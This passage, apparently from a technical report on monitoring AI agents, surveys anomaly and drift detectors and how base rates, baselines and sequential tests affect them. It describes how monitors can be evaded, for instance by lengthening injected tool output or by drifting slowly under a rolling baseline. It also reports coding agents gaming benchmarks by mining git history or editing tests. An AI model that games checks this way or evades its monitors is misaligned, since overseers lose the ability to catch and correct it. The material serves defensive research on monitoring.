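Operators have few records of bad runs, so researchers usually manufacture them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, started with 34,436 good runs from AgentBank, a public collection that covers reasoning, mathematics, coding, web navigation and tasks in simulated physical surroundings. They changed one step of each run and had a language model write the rest. For the refund agent, this might mean swapping the kettle's order number for another customer's and letting the model continue. Because the researchers chose which step to change, they knew where each error began without annotation. Some changes made the task fail, some added unnecessary steps, and others had the agent carry on after the task was finished or had become impossible. This produced 31,742 usable bad runs, which were paired with their originals to make a dataset of 63,484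 trajectories, half of them bad.

Liu and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to read a trajectory and report whether it is normal and, if not, which step went wrong first. On runs held back from training, it reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for bad runs and the F1 for good ones) of 81.8%. Without this training, Qwen3-4B reached 70.4%, the best result among four untrained models. Locating the faulty step was much harder, with the trained model scoring 53.8% and no untrained model scoring above 9.1%. An answer counted only if it gave the exact step and described the error in roughly matching words, because models had scored about 71.5% on the step number alone, often by guessing.

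The detector also seemed to generalise to new areas. When trained without the simulated physical tasks, it had a macro-F1 of 83.1% on them, compared with 83.8% when trained on all five areas, though its localisation score was 38.3% rather than 52.5%. But in all five areas, a language model wrote the end of every bad run, while the good runs came straight from AgentBank. A detector could therefore do well partly by recognising that model's writing, and the test on a new area doesn't rule this out.

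*Trajectory Guard* presents a much smaller model, meant to be fast enough for live use. One part turns the task into a vector of 128 numbers, and another reads the steps in order and produces a second vector of the same length. Training moves the two vectors closer together when the trajectory belongs to the task and further apart when it doesn't, so that a plan for the wrong task can be recognized by the distance between them. The model must also rebuild the steps from the second vector, which it should do poorly if the sequence is malformed. Its F1 was 0.92 on data in which GPT-5 had inserted one to three wrong steps into the bad runs. It took 32 milliseconds per run on a graphics processor, compared with 557 to 735 for large language models called over the internet. One of those, Gemini Flash 1.5, had a slightly higher F1 of 0.95.

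On the same data, two standard methods using averaged embeddings did worse than a rule that flags every run would have. Isolation forest had an F1 of 0.53 and a one-class boundary method had 0.55, while the rule would have scored 0.63 because 836 of the 1,836 test runs were bad.

*Trajectory Guard* also had a recall of 0.86 on 3,802 attacked runs from a security benchmark and 0.92 on 184 logs of failures in groups of agents. Neither set contains good runs, so these figures don't measure false alerts, and a detector that flagged everything would have had a recall of 1.

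The detector in *TraceAegis* learns rules from normal tool calls instead of training on bad runs. It learns the usual order of calls, splits each trace into short units, and has a language model summarise the conditions under which each unit occurs. One of its two test agents directs patients to hospital departments, where a learned rule might be that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. The detector flags a new trace if the order of calls is unfamiliar or the conditions do not hold. It can catch an agent that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, even though that sequence of tools is common.

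When the language model DeepSeek-V3 did the checking, F1 was 0.965 for the hospital agent and 0.932 for an agent that files purchase requests. Without the learned rules, the same model scored 0.850 and 0.842. In a trial inside a technology company, *TraceAegis* caught 132 of 140 planted disturbances in the order or content of an agent's calls, but the paper gives no count of false alerts there. All these agents follow a fairly fixed workflow, which suits learned rules. A general coding agent would probably produce many unfamiliar but harmless call sequences.

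Two detectors with nearly the same recall can differ greatly in how many false alarms they raise. *AegisUI* (Uddin and Hajira, 2026) studied agents that build screens for users, where an attack might be a button labelled "View invoice" that deletes the account. The test set had 600 good screens and 200 malicious ones. A random forest, a supervised method in which many decision trees vote, caught 148 malicious screens and flagged 3 good ones. An autoencoder trained only on good screens caught 147 but flagged 39 good ones. Isolation forest caught 87.

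### Silent failures and content-blind comparisons

In all of these tests, most of the faults were planted. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examines failures that arose naturally, focusing on silent ones, in which the agent misses its goal but triggers no error and ends with a fluent reply. The agent, based on Llama-3.1-8B, served simulated airline and retail customers in τ-bench, a benchmark that judges success by the final state of the company's database. Only 64 of 660 runs succeeded. In most of the others, the agent stopped too early, often by passing the customer to a human.

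The monitor reads the model's activations just before each action. It learns their average and spread from successful runs only, measures how far each step's activations are from that average, and scores the run by its most distant step. The table compares it with simpler signals from the same runs.

| What the monitor uses | AUROC, all runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the model's activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
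| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Distance in text embeddings | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Verdict of a language-model judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

Step count and transcript length are content-blind signals, since a program can compute them without interpreting the text. It is important to compare anomaly detectors against them because failing runs often differ from successful ones in such simple ways. If failing runs are longer, any score that grows with length will have a respectable AUROC, whatever else it measures.

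The activation score is vulnerable to this problem because a run with more steps has more chances to contain a distant one. When Naagarajan and Streif removed the part of the score that transcript length could predict, its AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679. On airline runs, step count predicted failure almost as well as the activations did. The evidence for using activations comes mainly from the retail runs, where step count was a weak predictor and failing transcripts were slightly shorter than successful ones. The evidence is also weaker for the least visible failures. Among runs without even a tool error, the AUROC was 0.624 (95% interval 0.523 to 0.720).

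The judge was Mistral-24B, a language model that read each transcript and decided whether the run had failed. It called 99% of the runs failures, so the researchers ranked the runs by the probability it gave to that verdict, but the ranking was no better than chance. A successful run can end in the same polite handover as a failed one. The evidence that separates them is in the database, so a judge that could query it might do far better.

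In another comparison, the text embeddings' AUROC dropped from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different language model played the customer, while the activation score's AUROC barely changed. An evaluation with simulated customers can therefore make a text monitor look good or bad for reasons unrelated to the agent.

Rules that ignore the content of a run are even harder to beat at finding the faulty step. On one set of 110 failed retail runs, always naming the last step was right 96% of the time, while the activation method was right 12% of the time. This is largely because, when no single action made the goal unreachable, the benchmark labels the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. Replaying the 596 failures in the main dataset confirmed a decisive step in only 66.

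### Why precision falls when bad runs are rare

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations, including those of *TrajAD*, *Trajectory Guard* and *TraceAegis*. In test sets with both good and bad runs, between 16% and 86% of the runs were bad. None of the evaluations varied that share.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose there are N runs and a share π of them are bad. A monitor with recall r flags Nπr bad runs, and with a false-positive rate f it flags N(1 − π)f good ones. In the formula for precision, N cancels out:

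precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose the refund agent completes 100,000 runs, of which 0.1% are bad, and the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor flags 90 of the 100 bad runs and 999 of the 99,900 good ones. Its precision is 90/1,089, or about 8%, so about eleven out of twelve alerts are false.

The ratio of true to false alerts shows what would help:

true alerts / false alerts = π/(1 − π) × r/f

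In this example, the ratio of true to false alerts is 1/999 × 90, or about 0.09. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%, because r/f would rise only from 90 to 100. With recall still at 90%, cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision to 47%. For half the alerts to be correct at that recall, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) concluded that a detector of computer break-ins is limited by its false-alarm rate rather than the share of break-ins it detects, and that the rate it needs may sometimes be unattainable. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging how likely something is from the evidence alone, without considering how rare it was to begin with. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (2012) list the paper's assumptions: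 a million audit records a day, one or two break-ins with ten records each, and one security officer. With two break-ins, 20 of the million records come from break-ins. Even a detector that catches all 20 would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 50,000 for half its alerts to be correct.

Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic runs in which text planted in a tool's output may hijack the agent. One detector, a logistic regression, estimated the probability of an attack from how often the agent called each tool and ten features of its behaviour, such as the number of steps and the length of the tools' outputs. It had an AUROC of 0.879. With a threshold chosen to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, it caught 77% of the attacks in new runs and flagged 19% of the runs without one. If 2% of runs were attacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or about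 12 false alerts for each true one.

The next table applies the formula to this detector and several others, assuming recall and the false-positive rate are the same as in the tests. Where a paper does not give the false-positive rate, the table uses one calculated from the published precision and recall. The Naagarajan and Streif row is for a version that combines activations with tool errors and text embeddings.

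| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision in its own test | Precision if 1% are bad | Precision if 0.1% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, Uddin and Hajira | 74% | 0.5% | 98% | 60% | 13% |
| *TraceAegis*, hospital agent with DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 3% | 97% | 23% | 3% |
| *Trajectory Guard* | 91% | 5% | 94% | 16% | 2% |
| Autoencoder, Uddin and Hajira | 74% | 6.5% | 79% | 10% | 1% |
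| Combined score, Naagarajan and Streif | 63% | 10% | 98% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Logistic regression, Abbasi and colleagues | 77% | 19% | 80% | 4% | 0.4% |

Naagarajan and Streif's combined score reached 98% precision in their test only because 87% of the test runs were failures. Uddin and Hajira call the autoencoder's 6.5% false-positive rate manageable for a monitor that only observes, but it would produce about 6,500 false alerts on 100,000 screens.

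The random forest does best in the table because of its low false-positive rate, not its recall. That rate comes from 3 flagged screens out of 600, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.5%. If 0.1% of screens are malicious, precision could be anywhere from 5% to 42%. A test set with a few hundred good runs is too small to show whether a monitor will be usable when attacks are rare.

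Precision also depends on the kind of good runs in the test. AgentDrift contains ordinary good runs and "hard negatives", which are good runs that are harder to tell apart from attacks. The logistic regression flagged 12% of the ordinary runs and 39% of the hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all good runs were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. An operator whose agents often do unusual but legitimate work can expect precision closer to 0.039.

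Ordinary task failures may affect several percent of runs, and far more for a weak agent like the one on τ-bench, but successful attacks should be much rarer. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can foresee misconduct, assumes a misconduct rate of 8%, based on the share of chatbot requests that are malicious. The model sees only the steps before the first openly unethical action and must predict whether the run will end in one. People scored an F1 of 0.907 on this task.

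Under the benchmark's standard, a useful monitor misses at most 25% of the bad runs and has a precision of at least 70%. No model met both limits. At the assumed 8% rate, every alert from GPT-5.4 was correct, but it missed 31% of the bad runs. Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but about two in three of its alerts were false. A version of Qwen3-30B came closest, missing 27% with a precision of 89%. These monitors are language models rather than anomaly detectors, but the same formula applies to them. The 8% rate is also 80 times the rate in the refund example.

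### Adding a second check

One remedy is to run a slower, more careful check only on the flagged runs. In the refund example, a second monitor could compare each flagged payment with the price on the order. Suppose it confirms 90% of the flagged runs that are bad and wrongly confirms 5% of those that are good. That leaves 81 of the 90 true alerts and about 50 of the 999 false ones, which raises precision from 8% to 62%. The second monitor has to examine only 1,089 of the 100,000 runs, so it can use a fair amount of time and compute on each.

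Adding the second monitor lowers recall from 90% to 81%. It doesn't check the 10 bad runs that the first monitor missed, and it wrongly clears another 9.

The gain in precision also depends on the two monitors making different mistakes. Abbasi and colleagues found that three of their detectors flagged hard negatives more often than ordinary good runs, so stacking them would remove fewer false alerts than their separate error rates suggest. If the second monitor confirmed 30% of the first one's false alerts, 300 would remain and precision would be only 21%. This is a reason to base the second check on different evidence, such as payment records if the first monitor uses the agent's tool calls.

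An operator could also lower the first monitor's threshold so that it misses fewer bad runs. The last row below shows the results if this raises the first monitor's recall to 98% and its false-positive rate to 5%, and if the second monitor wrongly confirms 5% of the good runs it checks.

| Set-up | Runs the second monitor examines | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
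| First monitor alone | 0 | 90 | 999 | 8% | 90% |
| Second monitor, separate mistakes | 1,089 | 81 | 50 | 62% | 81% |
| Second monitor, overlapping mistakes | 1,089 | 81 | 300 | 21% | 81% |
| Lower first threshold, separate mistakes | 5,093 | 88 | 250 | 26% | 88% |

Compared with the second row, the lower threshold catches seven more bad runs but produces 200 more false alerts and requires nearly five times as many second checks. That may be worthwhile if a missed run could cost the shop thousands of dollars, but not if it costs $40.

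### Unfamiliar tools and new benchmarks

These calculations assume that recall and the false-positive rate will be the same in real use as in the test. Abbasi and colleagues checked this assumption by hiding tool names and by moving to another benchmark.

In the first experiment, they replaced some of the tool names in the test runs with a marker for an unknown tool, as if the agent had received new tools since training. They compared the logistic regression with a version that uses only the ten behavioural features and with a recurrent network that reads both those features and the sequence of tool names.

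| Detector | AUROC, all tools familiar | AUROC, no tools familiar | False-positive rate, all familiar | False-positive rate, none familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of tools and behaviour | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |
| Tool counts and behaviour | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |

The detectors' ranking reverses completely. They already performed about equally well when half of the tool calls used familiar tools, so an operator who chose the recurrent network for its test score could lose that advantage after one large update to the agent.

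This happened mostly because no training run contained an unknown tool, so the network never learned how to handle one, and unknown tools pushed almost every run towards "attack". Abbasi and colleagues largely fixed this by replacing 20% of the tool names with the unknown marker during training. The retrained network kept its AUROC on familiar tools and had a false-positive rate of 5% to 7% throughout. When every tool was new, its AUROC was 0.794, still slightly lower than that of the behavioural features alone.

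Thresholds can fail even without this gap. Another detector used text embeddings, which can represent a new tool's name without special training. Abbasi and colleagues tested it on types of work absent from its training data, such as coding or medical tasks. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to as much as 10.6% on some types, and on two others its recall fell sharply instead. They advise operators to check the threshold on their own agents' runs before trusting any alerts.

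In the second experiment, the researchers took the detectors trained on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of five language models under attack. The AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The same types of detector reached between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo runs, which shows that the task was learnable.

A simple word-frequency detector helps explain this. It had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, partly because the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary good training runs and only 5% of the attacked ones. On AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in no good run. A detector can therefore score almost perfectly on either benchmark by learning how the benchmark's creators wrote the data. This makes the worry about the manufactured runs in *TrajAD* more serious, although Abbasi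 and colleagues did not test that detector.

The behavioural features had a similar weakness. Attacked runs in AgentDrift tended to have short tool outputs, and the detectors relied heavily on that. An attacker who plants text in a tool's output can make the output longer. Adding 1,200 characters cut the logistic regression's recall from 77% to 3% and the recurrent network's from 68% to zero. The experiment did not test whether the longer text would still hijack an agent, but there is no obvious reason it would not.

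One monitor, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did work on AgentDojo. It has a language model compare each new action with the original request and the earlier steps, and flags any action that seems to serve a goal other than the user's. Its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. It needed no training on either benchmark and did not see the tools' outputs, so it could not have relied on the fixed phrases. However, Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, which may have inflated these scores.

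This result probably differs from the language-model judge's failure on τ-bench because the two tasks involved different kinds of problems. An agent that emails a customer list to a stranger reveals the problem through its actions, whereas an agent that politely gives up may leave no sign of failure in the transcript.

AlignmentCheck still has low precision when attacks are rare. With Llama, it flagged 90% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs and 17% of the good ones, so its precision at a 2% attack rate would be about 10%. With Claude, it flagged only 4% of the good runs, and its precision would be 32%. But on AgentDrift, the Claude version did worse than the Llama version. It flagged 31% of the good runs, and its precision would be 5%.

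### Ranking runs for review

These difficulties are familiar from network intrusion detection. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) examines why network operators rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions despite years of research. It argues that finding attacks differs fundamentally from the tasks where machine learning succeeds. According to lecture slides from UC Riverside, the main obstacles it identifies include the serious consequences of errors, the great variety of normal activity, and a "semantic gap" between a detector's output and what it means for the operator.

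The refund agent illustrates the semantic gap. An anomaly score can show that forty refunds in ten minutes are unusual, but not whether the cause is fraud, a faulty batch of kettles or an agent stuck in a loop. Someone has to investigate the cause, which takes time even when it is harmless.

According to slides from Stanford, Sommer and Paxson advise narrowing the detector's scope, preferring to classify known types of problem over looking for outliers, and giving analysts information that speeds up their checks. Some results on agents fit this advice. *TraceAegis* did well on agents with narrow workflows, and the random forest, which had examples of attacks to learn from, raised far fewer false alerts than the autoencoder. But following the advice gives up the chance to catch problems that nobody has foreseen, which was part of the appeal of anomaly detection.

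Even when failures are rare, a monitor with a precision of 8% can still be very useful. In the refund example, someone who reads the 1,089 flagged runs finds 90 bad ones, compared with about one in 1,089 runs picked at random. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using their monitor to rank runs for human review, not to replace it. If 1% of 10,000 runs fail, their combined score flags 1,053 runs and catches 63 of the 100 failures, six times as many as reading the same number of runs at random. The other 37 failures are among the runs that nobody reads. The researchers also warn that a company could use such a monitor to drop failing runs quietly, and suggest keeping its alerts in the audit trail.

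A useful ranking puts attacks at the top, and AUROC is a poor guide to whether it does. On AgentDrift, the logistic regression and AlignmentCheck with Llama had similar AUROCs, 0.879 and 0.856. Abbasi and colleagues also calculated average precision, which reflects the share of runs that are attacks as a reviewer works down from the highest score. At a 2% attack rate, it was 0.232 for the logistic regression and 0.089 for AlignmentCheck, so a reviewer with time for only a few runs would find far fewer attacks with AlignmentCheck. On AgentDojo, however, the same logistic regression ranked runs no better than chance.

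## How is a baseline built, and how is a change in behaviour detected?

Suppose the refund agent paid customers without opening the refund policy in 30% of this week's runs. Whether this is a change depends on the baseline, the reference behaviour the monitor compares it with. A rise from the usual 10% would be a change, but if the share has been 30% since the first day, the shop may have a problem even though nothing has changed.

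### Four possible baselines

| Baseline | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own history | A change in this agent | A fault present from the start looks normal |
| Similar agents over the same period | One agent departing from the others | Different tasks or models cause harmless differences |
| Runs known to be good | Behaviour unlike success, even on the first day | Someone has to check the runs |
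| Another group of runs on the same tasks | Behaviour peculiar to one model or condition | Misbehaviour common to both groups stays hidden |

An agent's own history is usually the closest baseline for its current behaviour, because the customers, tools and instructions are the same. Similar agents are a looser match, and a threshold taken from them can fail badly. Dubey applied monitors without changes to 1,882 runs from another project's agents. The scores ranked failed runs above healthy ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745, but a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms caught only 4.8% of the failures. A baseline from other agents may therefore help a reviewer choose which runs to read, even if it is not reliable enough for automatic alerts.

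Runs known to be good are the safest baseline, provided they were checked for more than their outcome. In the bibliography task, even the successful runs ignored the prescribed procedure.

A new agent has no history to build a baseline from, which is called the cold start problem. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends a separate baseline for each agent, built from two to four weeks of data. The baseline is more precise if the agent is busy. With 50 refunds a day, two weeks give 700 runs, and a measured share of 10% could reflect a true share between about 8% and 12%. With 5 refunds a day, the range is about 3% to 17%, and the operator could easily miss a doubling of the share. Whole weeks also matter, because a baseline without weekends would make every Saturday look unusual.

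Some methods can start sooner. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found that as few as 30 calibration examples kept false alarms under control in its tests, which included data from an AI system that writes clinical notes. But 30 runs cover rare behaviour poorly, since something the agent legitimately does in 2% of runs has a 55% chance of not appearing among them. Until it has more data, a shop could use pre-launch test runs or runs from similar agents as a temporary baseline.

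### Fixed and rolling baselines

Baselines also need updating. AWS warns that one frozen at launch will eventually flag every day as anomalous, and recommends a rolling window that operators update weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. But bad behaviour can then enter the window and become part of the baseline. Suppose the share of refunds paid without opening the policy rises by one percentage point a month, from 10% to 30% over 20 months. With 1,500 refunds a month, chance alone often moves the share by a point, so no month looks very different from the last.

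*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) shows both problems in a simulation. Five agents answered 50 questions and learned from each other. The right answers to ten of the questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. The monitor reduced the group's behaviour to one number per round and raised an alarm when that number was too many standard deviations from its baseline average. Ordinary learning caused repeated alarms when the baseline was fixed, but most of these alarms disappeared with a rolling baseline of the previous 200 rounds.

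The researchers then had one agent give a planted answer in up to 75% of its replies. The rolling monitor clearly detected the change when the agent reached that rate within 10 rounds. When the increase took 800 rounds, the monitor's limits moved with the behaviour, so the monitored value stayed mostly within them while the other agents' accuracy slowly fell and settled at a lower level.

After a sudden, lasting change, a rolling window of w observations contains only new behaviour once w observations have passed. From then on, the monitor raises alarms no more often than it did before the change, so a shop with a two-week window has two weeks to notice. Helm and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an attacker with enough compromised agents can shift the group's behaviour by any amount up to a ceiling without noticeably raising the alarm rate, as long as the shift is slow enough.

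Operators can keep both a rolling baseline and the original one. The rolling baseline detects sudden changes without constant false alarms, and an occasional comparison with the original shows how much the agent's behaviour has changed since launch. That comparison will also pick up every legitimate change, so someone has to review it.

### Comparing groups of runs

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, present a tool for finding misbehaviour that nobody has described in advance. It compares groups of runs, such as several models on the same benchmark, and points a human reviewer to actions that are unusually common in one group:

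1. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, giving what the agent did and the likely reason. It leaves out the names of files and projects, so that the same kind of action in two projects gets nearly the same summary.
2. An embedding model turns each summary into a vector.
3. The tool places the vectors on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.
4. For each group, it estimates how densely the actions fill each part of the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
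5. It suggests a reading order that favours actions from areas where the group is overrepresented, and spreads the choices out so that the reviewer does not read twenty copies of one action.

The researchers tested it on three collections with over 63,000 actions in total. In two of them, coding agents could find the correct solution in the project's git history, the record of earlier and later versions of the code. In the third, ImpossibleBench, agents can pass only by cheating, for instance by editing the tests. The last three columns show the average number of actions a reviewer reads up to and including the first confirmed case of misbehaviour.

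| Group under review | Compared with | Misbehaving actions | Full method | No comparison between groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 on Commit0 | 14 other models | 17.3% | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-5 on ImpossibleBench | GPT-5 on the original tasks | 1.1% | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| iQuest-Coder on SWE-bench | 4 other models | 3.3% | 3 | 4 | 29 |

In every case, the reviewer had to read text amounting to less than 5% of one average transcript. The problem in Commit0 was previously unknown. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the old history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost 12 to 13 points.

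Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two collections, a version that favoured the densest areas within the group did about as well, apparently because the exploits already formed compact clusters there. The counts also assume that the reviewer looks at the right group, but an operator with 15 models would have to look through several groups.

The Commit0 result shows that the comparison group need not be entirely clean. Some of the 14 other models also exploited the same history, but MiniMax-M2.5 did it often enough to stand out. If all the models had done it equally often, the difference would have disappeared. Zhong and colleagues add that misbehaviour in only a few runs may not form a visible cluster, and that many differences are just different ways of working. These limits make the method better suited to periodic review than to live alerts.

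A person also has to recognise the problem. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of the git commands and asked whether it was suspicious, the model called it a routine step. The model identified the exploit only after the researchers described it.

### How far apart are two distributions?

A monitor that compares two periods needs a number for the difference between them. The most common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the new distribution and Q the baseline,

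D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x. Suppose the share of runs that skip the policy rises from 10% to 30%. The divergence is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9), or about 0.154. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The KL divergence is not symmetric, so swapping P and Q here gives a different value, 0.116. It is also infinite if the agent does something that never occurs in the baseline, such as using a newly installed tool, so operators often add a small count to every category. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. In this example it is about 0.032, and it cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.693).

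*Agent Drift* (2026) proposes a stability index for groups of agents. It uses the chi-squared statistic, which compares observed counts with expected ones, to measure changes in how often an agent picks each tool. It uses KL divergence for the values the agent passes to a tool, and Levenshtein distance for the order of tool calls. Levenshtein distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another.

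A divergence measures the size of a difference but not the strength of the evidence for it. Three skips in 10 runs and 30 skips in 100 runs both have a divergence of 0.154 from the baseline. If the true skip rate is still 10%, three or more skips in 10 runs happen about 7% of the time, whereas 30 or more in 100 runs happen less than once in a million. A fixed limit on divergence would therefore cause many false alarms for an agent with few runs.

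### Adding up small changes

Many harmful changes are too small to stand out on any one day. The CUSUM, or cumulative sum, is a method that E. S. Page published in 1954 to detect them. It turns each observation into a z-score against the baseline and updates a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k), starting from S_0 = 0

The monitor subtracts the allowance k each time, so ordinary variation tends to cancel out. The total never falls below zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches a limit h.

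If k = 0.5 and h = 5, and the daily share of refunds without a policy check rises by exactly one standard deviation and stays there, each day adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the running total, which reaches the threshold h on the tenth day. A monitor that raises an alarm only when a single z-score reaches 3 would never detect this change.

Because real observations vary around their average, the simple threshold does eventually detect the change. If daily values are independent and follow a bell curve, it takes about 44 days on average, compared with roughly 10 for the CUSUM. The CUSUM is faster even though it raises fewer false alarms, about one every 930 days when nothing has changed, compared with about one every 740 for the simple threshold. For a very large change, the simple threshold is slightly faster, because it can react to one extreme day. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026)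 notes that there is a limit to how quickly any method can detect a change at a given false-alarm rate, and that the CUSUM comes close to this limit when false alarms are rare.

The same recursion works within a single run, with steps in place of days. Dubey uses it to add up prediction errors and compares it with a Mahalanobis distance that scores each step separately. In 1,002 runs with planted faults, the CUSUM monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than the Mahalanobis monitor's when at least nine steps remained after the fault began, but only 9 points higher when three or fewer remained. On the other project's trajectories, 61% of failures ended within three steps of going wrong, so a CUSUM monitor would have very few errors to add up.

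### Checking again and again

False alarms add up over daily tests just as they do over the steps of a run. If each test has a 1% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent daily tests is 63%.

*Who Drifted* (2026) compared drift detection methods on streams of checks on a language model that grades other systems' outputs. A rolling z-test, which the paper describes as the industry default, raised a false alarm on 75% of drift-free streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A calibrated relative of the CUSUM reduced those rates to 8% and 3%, but detected a subtle change in the grader's leniency in only 8% and 40% of streams. An e-process had a false alarm rate of about 3% and detected the same change in 97% and 83% of streams.

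An e-process can be understood as a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose the monitor starts with $1 of play money. After each refund, it multiplies its money by 3 if the agent skipped the policy and by 7/9 if the agent opened it. Each multiplier is the probability of that outcome if the agent skips the policy on 30% of refunds, divided by its probability if the agent skips it on 10%, which gives 30%/10% = 3 and 70%/90% = 7/9. While the true share is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the bet is fair and makes no profit on average.

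Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money ever reaches $100 to 1%. If the chance were 2%, a player who stopped on reaching $100 would leave with at least $2 on average, which is impossible in a fair game that costs $1 to enter. The 1% limit covers the entire stream, so it holds even if the operator checks after every run, however long the stream continues.

If the share does rise to 30%, the money grows, and nine skips in 30 runs turn $1 into about $100. The KL divergence is the average growth per run in the logarithm of the money, so dividing ln(100) by the divergence, 0.154, gives the expected delay of about 30 runs. A change with half the divergence would take twice as long to detect.

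The game is fair only if the baseline is known. If the true share was 12% all along, which 700 runs cannot rule out, the average multiplier is 1.04 and the chance of ever reaching $100 could be as high as 3.5%. Zhou and colleagues instead estimate the expected value from the calibration set and prove that their guarantee holds as this set becomes large.

Conformal test martingales bet on conformal p-values, the ranks introduced earlier, which removes the need to know the baseline distribution. In the usual version, each new score is ranked among all scores so far. If nothing changes, these p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, so any payoff that averages 1 over that range is fair. One example is 1/(2√p), which multiplies the money by 5 when p = 0.01 and by 0.5 when p = 1. After a change, however, the new scores join the comparison pool. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown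 Times* (2026) explains that the new behaviour then gradually looks typical and the evidence weakens, much as it does with a rolling baseline.

### Changes that come late

Betting also detects a change more slowly when the agent has behaved normally for a long time. In the refund example, 100 normal runs with ten skips reduce the $1 to about $0.00001. If the share of skips then rises to 30%, reaching $100 takes about 106 runs instead of 30, because the monitor first has to win back its losses. After 1,000 normal runs, it takes about 787.

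Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that standard conformal martingales can have this problem, with a delay that grows in proportion to the time before the change. They fix this by starting a new bet at every observation, so that one always begins close to the change, with no old losses. To keep the 1% limit for the whole stream, the starting amounts of all the bets must add up to no more than $1, so later bets start with less. With the starting amounts from one of their simulations, the 787 runs in the refund example would fall to about 95.

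The new method's delay provably grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change, divided by the KL divergence, and no method can do better in the long run. In a simulation where the average rose by 1.2 standard deviations, the new method detected the latest change tested about 350 times faster than the old one. But the proofs assume independent observations, which an agent that keeps notes between customers doesn't produce. Comparing new scores with a fixed reference set does not by itself solve the problem of late changes. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* tested an existing method of that kind, and its median delay was about nine times longer when the change came after 4,000 normal observations.

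An operator who can accept occasional false alarms can detect changes faster by starting every new bet with a full $1. The total of these bets is called an e-detector, and the method of Zhou and colleagues is one example. A limit of $100 guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 observations, which is much weaker than a 1% chance over the whole stream. For an agent with 50 refunds a day, that could mean a false alarm every two days, so the shop would need a far higher limit. The CUSUM belongs to the same family, since its return to zero amounts to dropping a losing bet and starting again.

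### Stopping a run that is going wrong

Sequential tests can also detect, before a single run ends, that it is likely to fail. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proposes an e-process alarm that a monitor can check after every document search or tool call. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) tests a related idea with verifiers, which are models that score how well a run is going after each step. It divides the probability of seeing the scores so far in a failed run by the probability of seeing them in a successful one, so a high ratio is evidence of failure.

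Like Dubey, the researchers set the threshold from the highest value reached in each successful calibration run. They don't rely on Ville's inequality because the ratio is only an estimate. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of successful runs will raise an alarm, an operator needs at least 59 successful calibration runs. Lowering the 5% to 1% raises that number to 299. Estimating the ratio also requires examples of failed runs, which many operators lack.

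They tested it on six sets of mathematical problems and factual questions with three agents, and it kept false alarms within the chosen limit. The table shows the results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with the false alarm limit set at 40%.

| Method | Good runs flagged | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's own score as the threshold | 60% | 84% |
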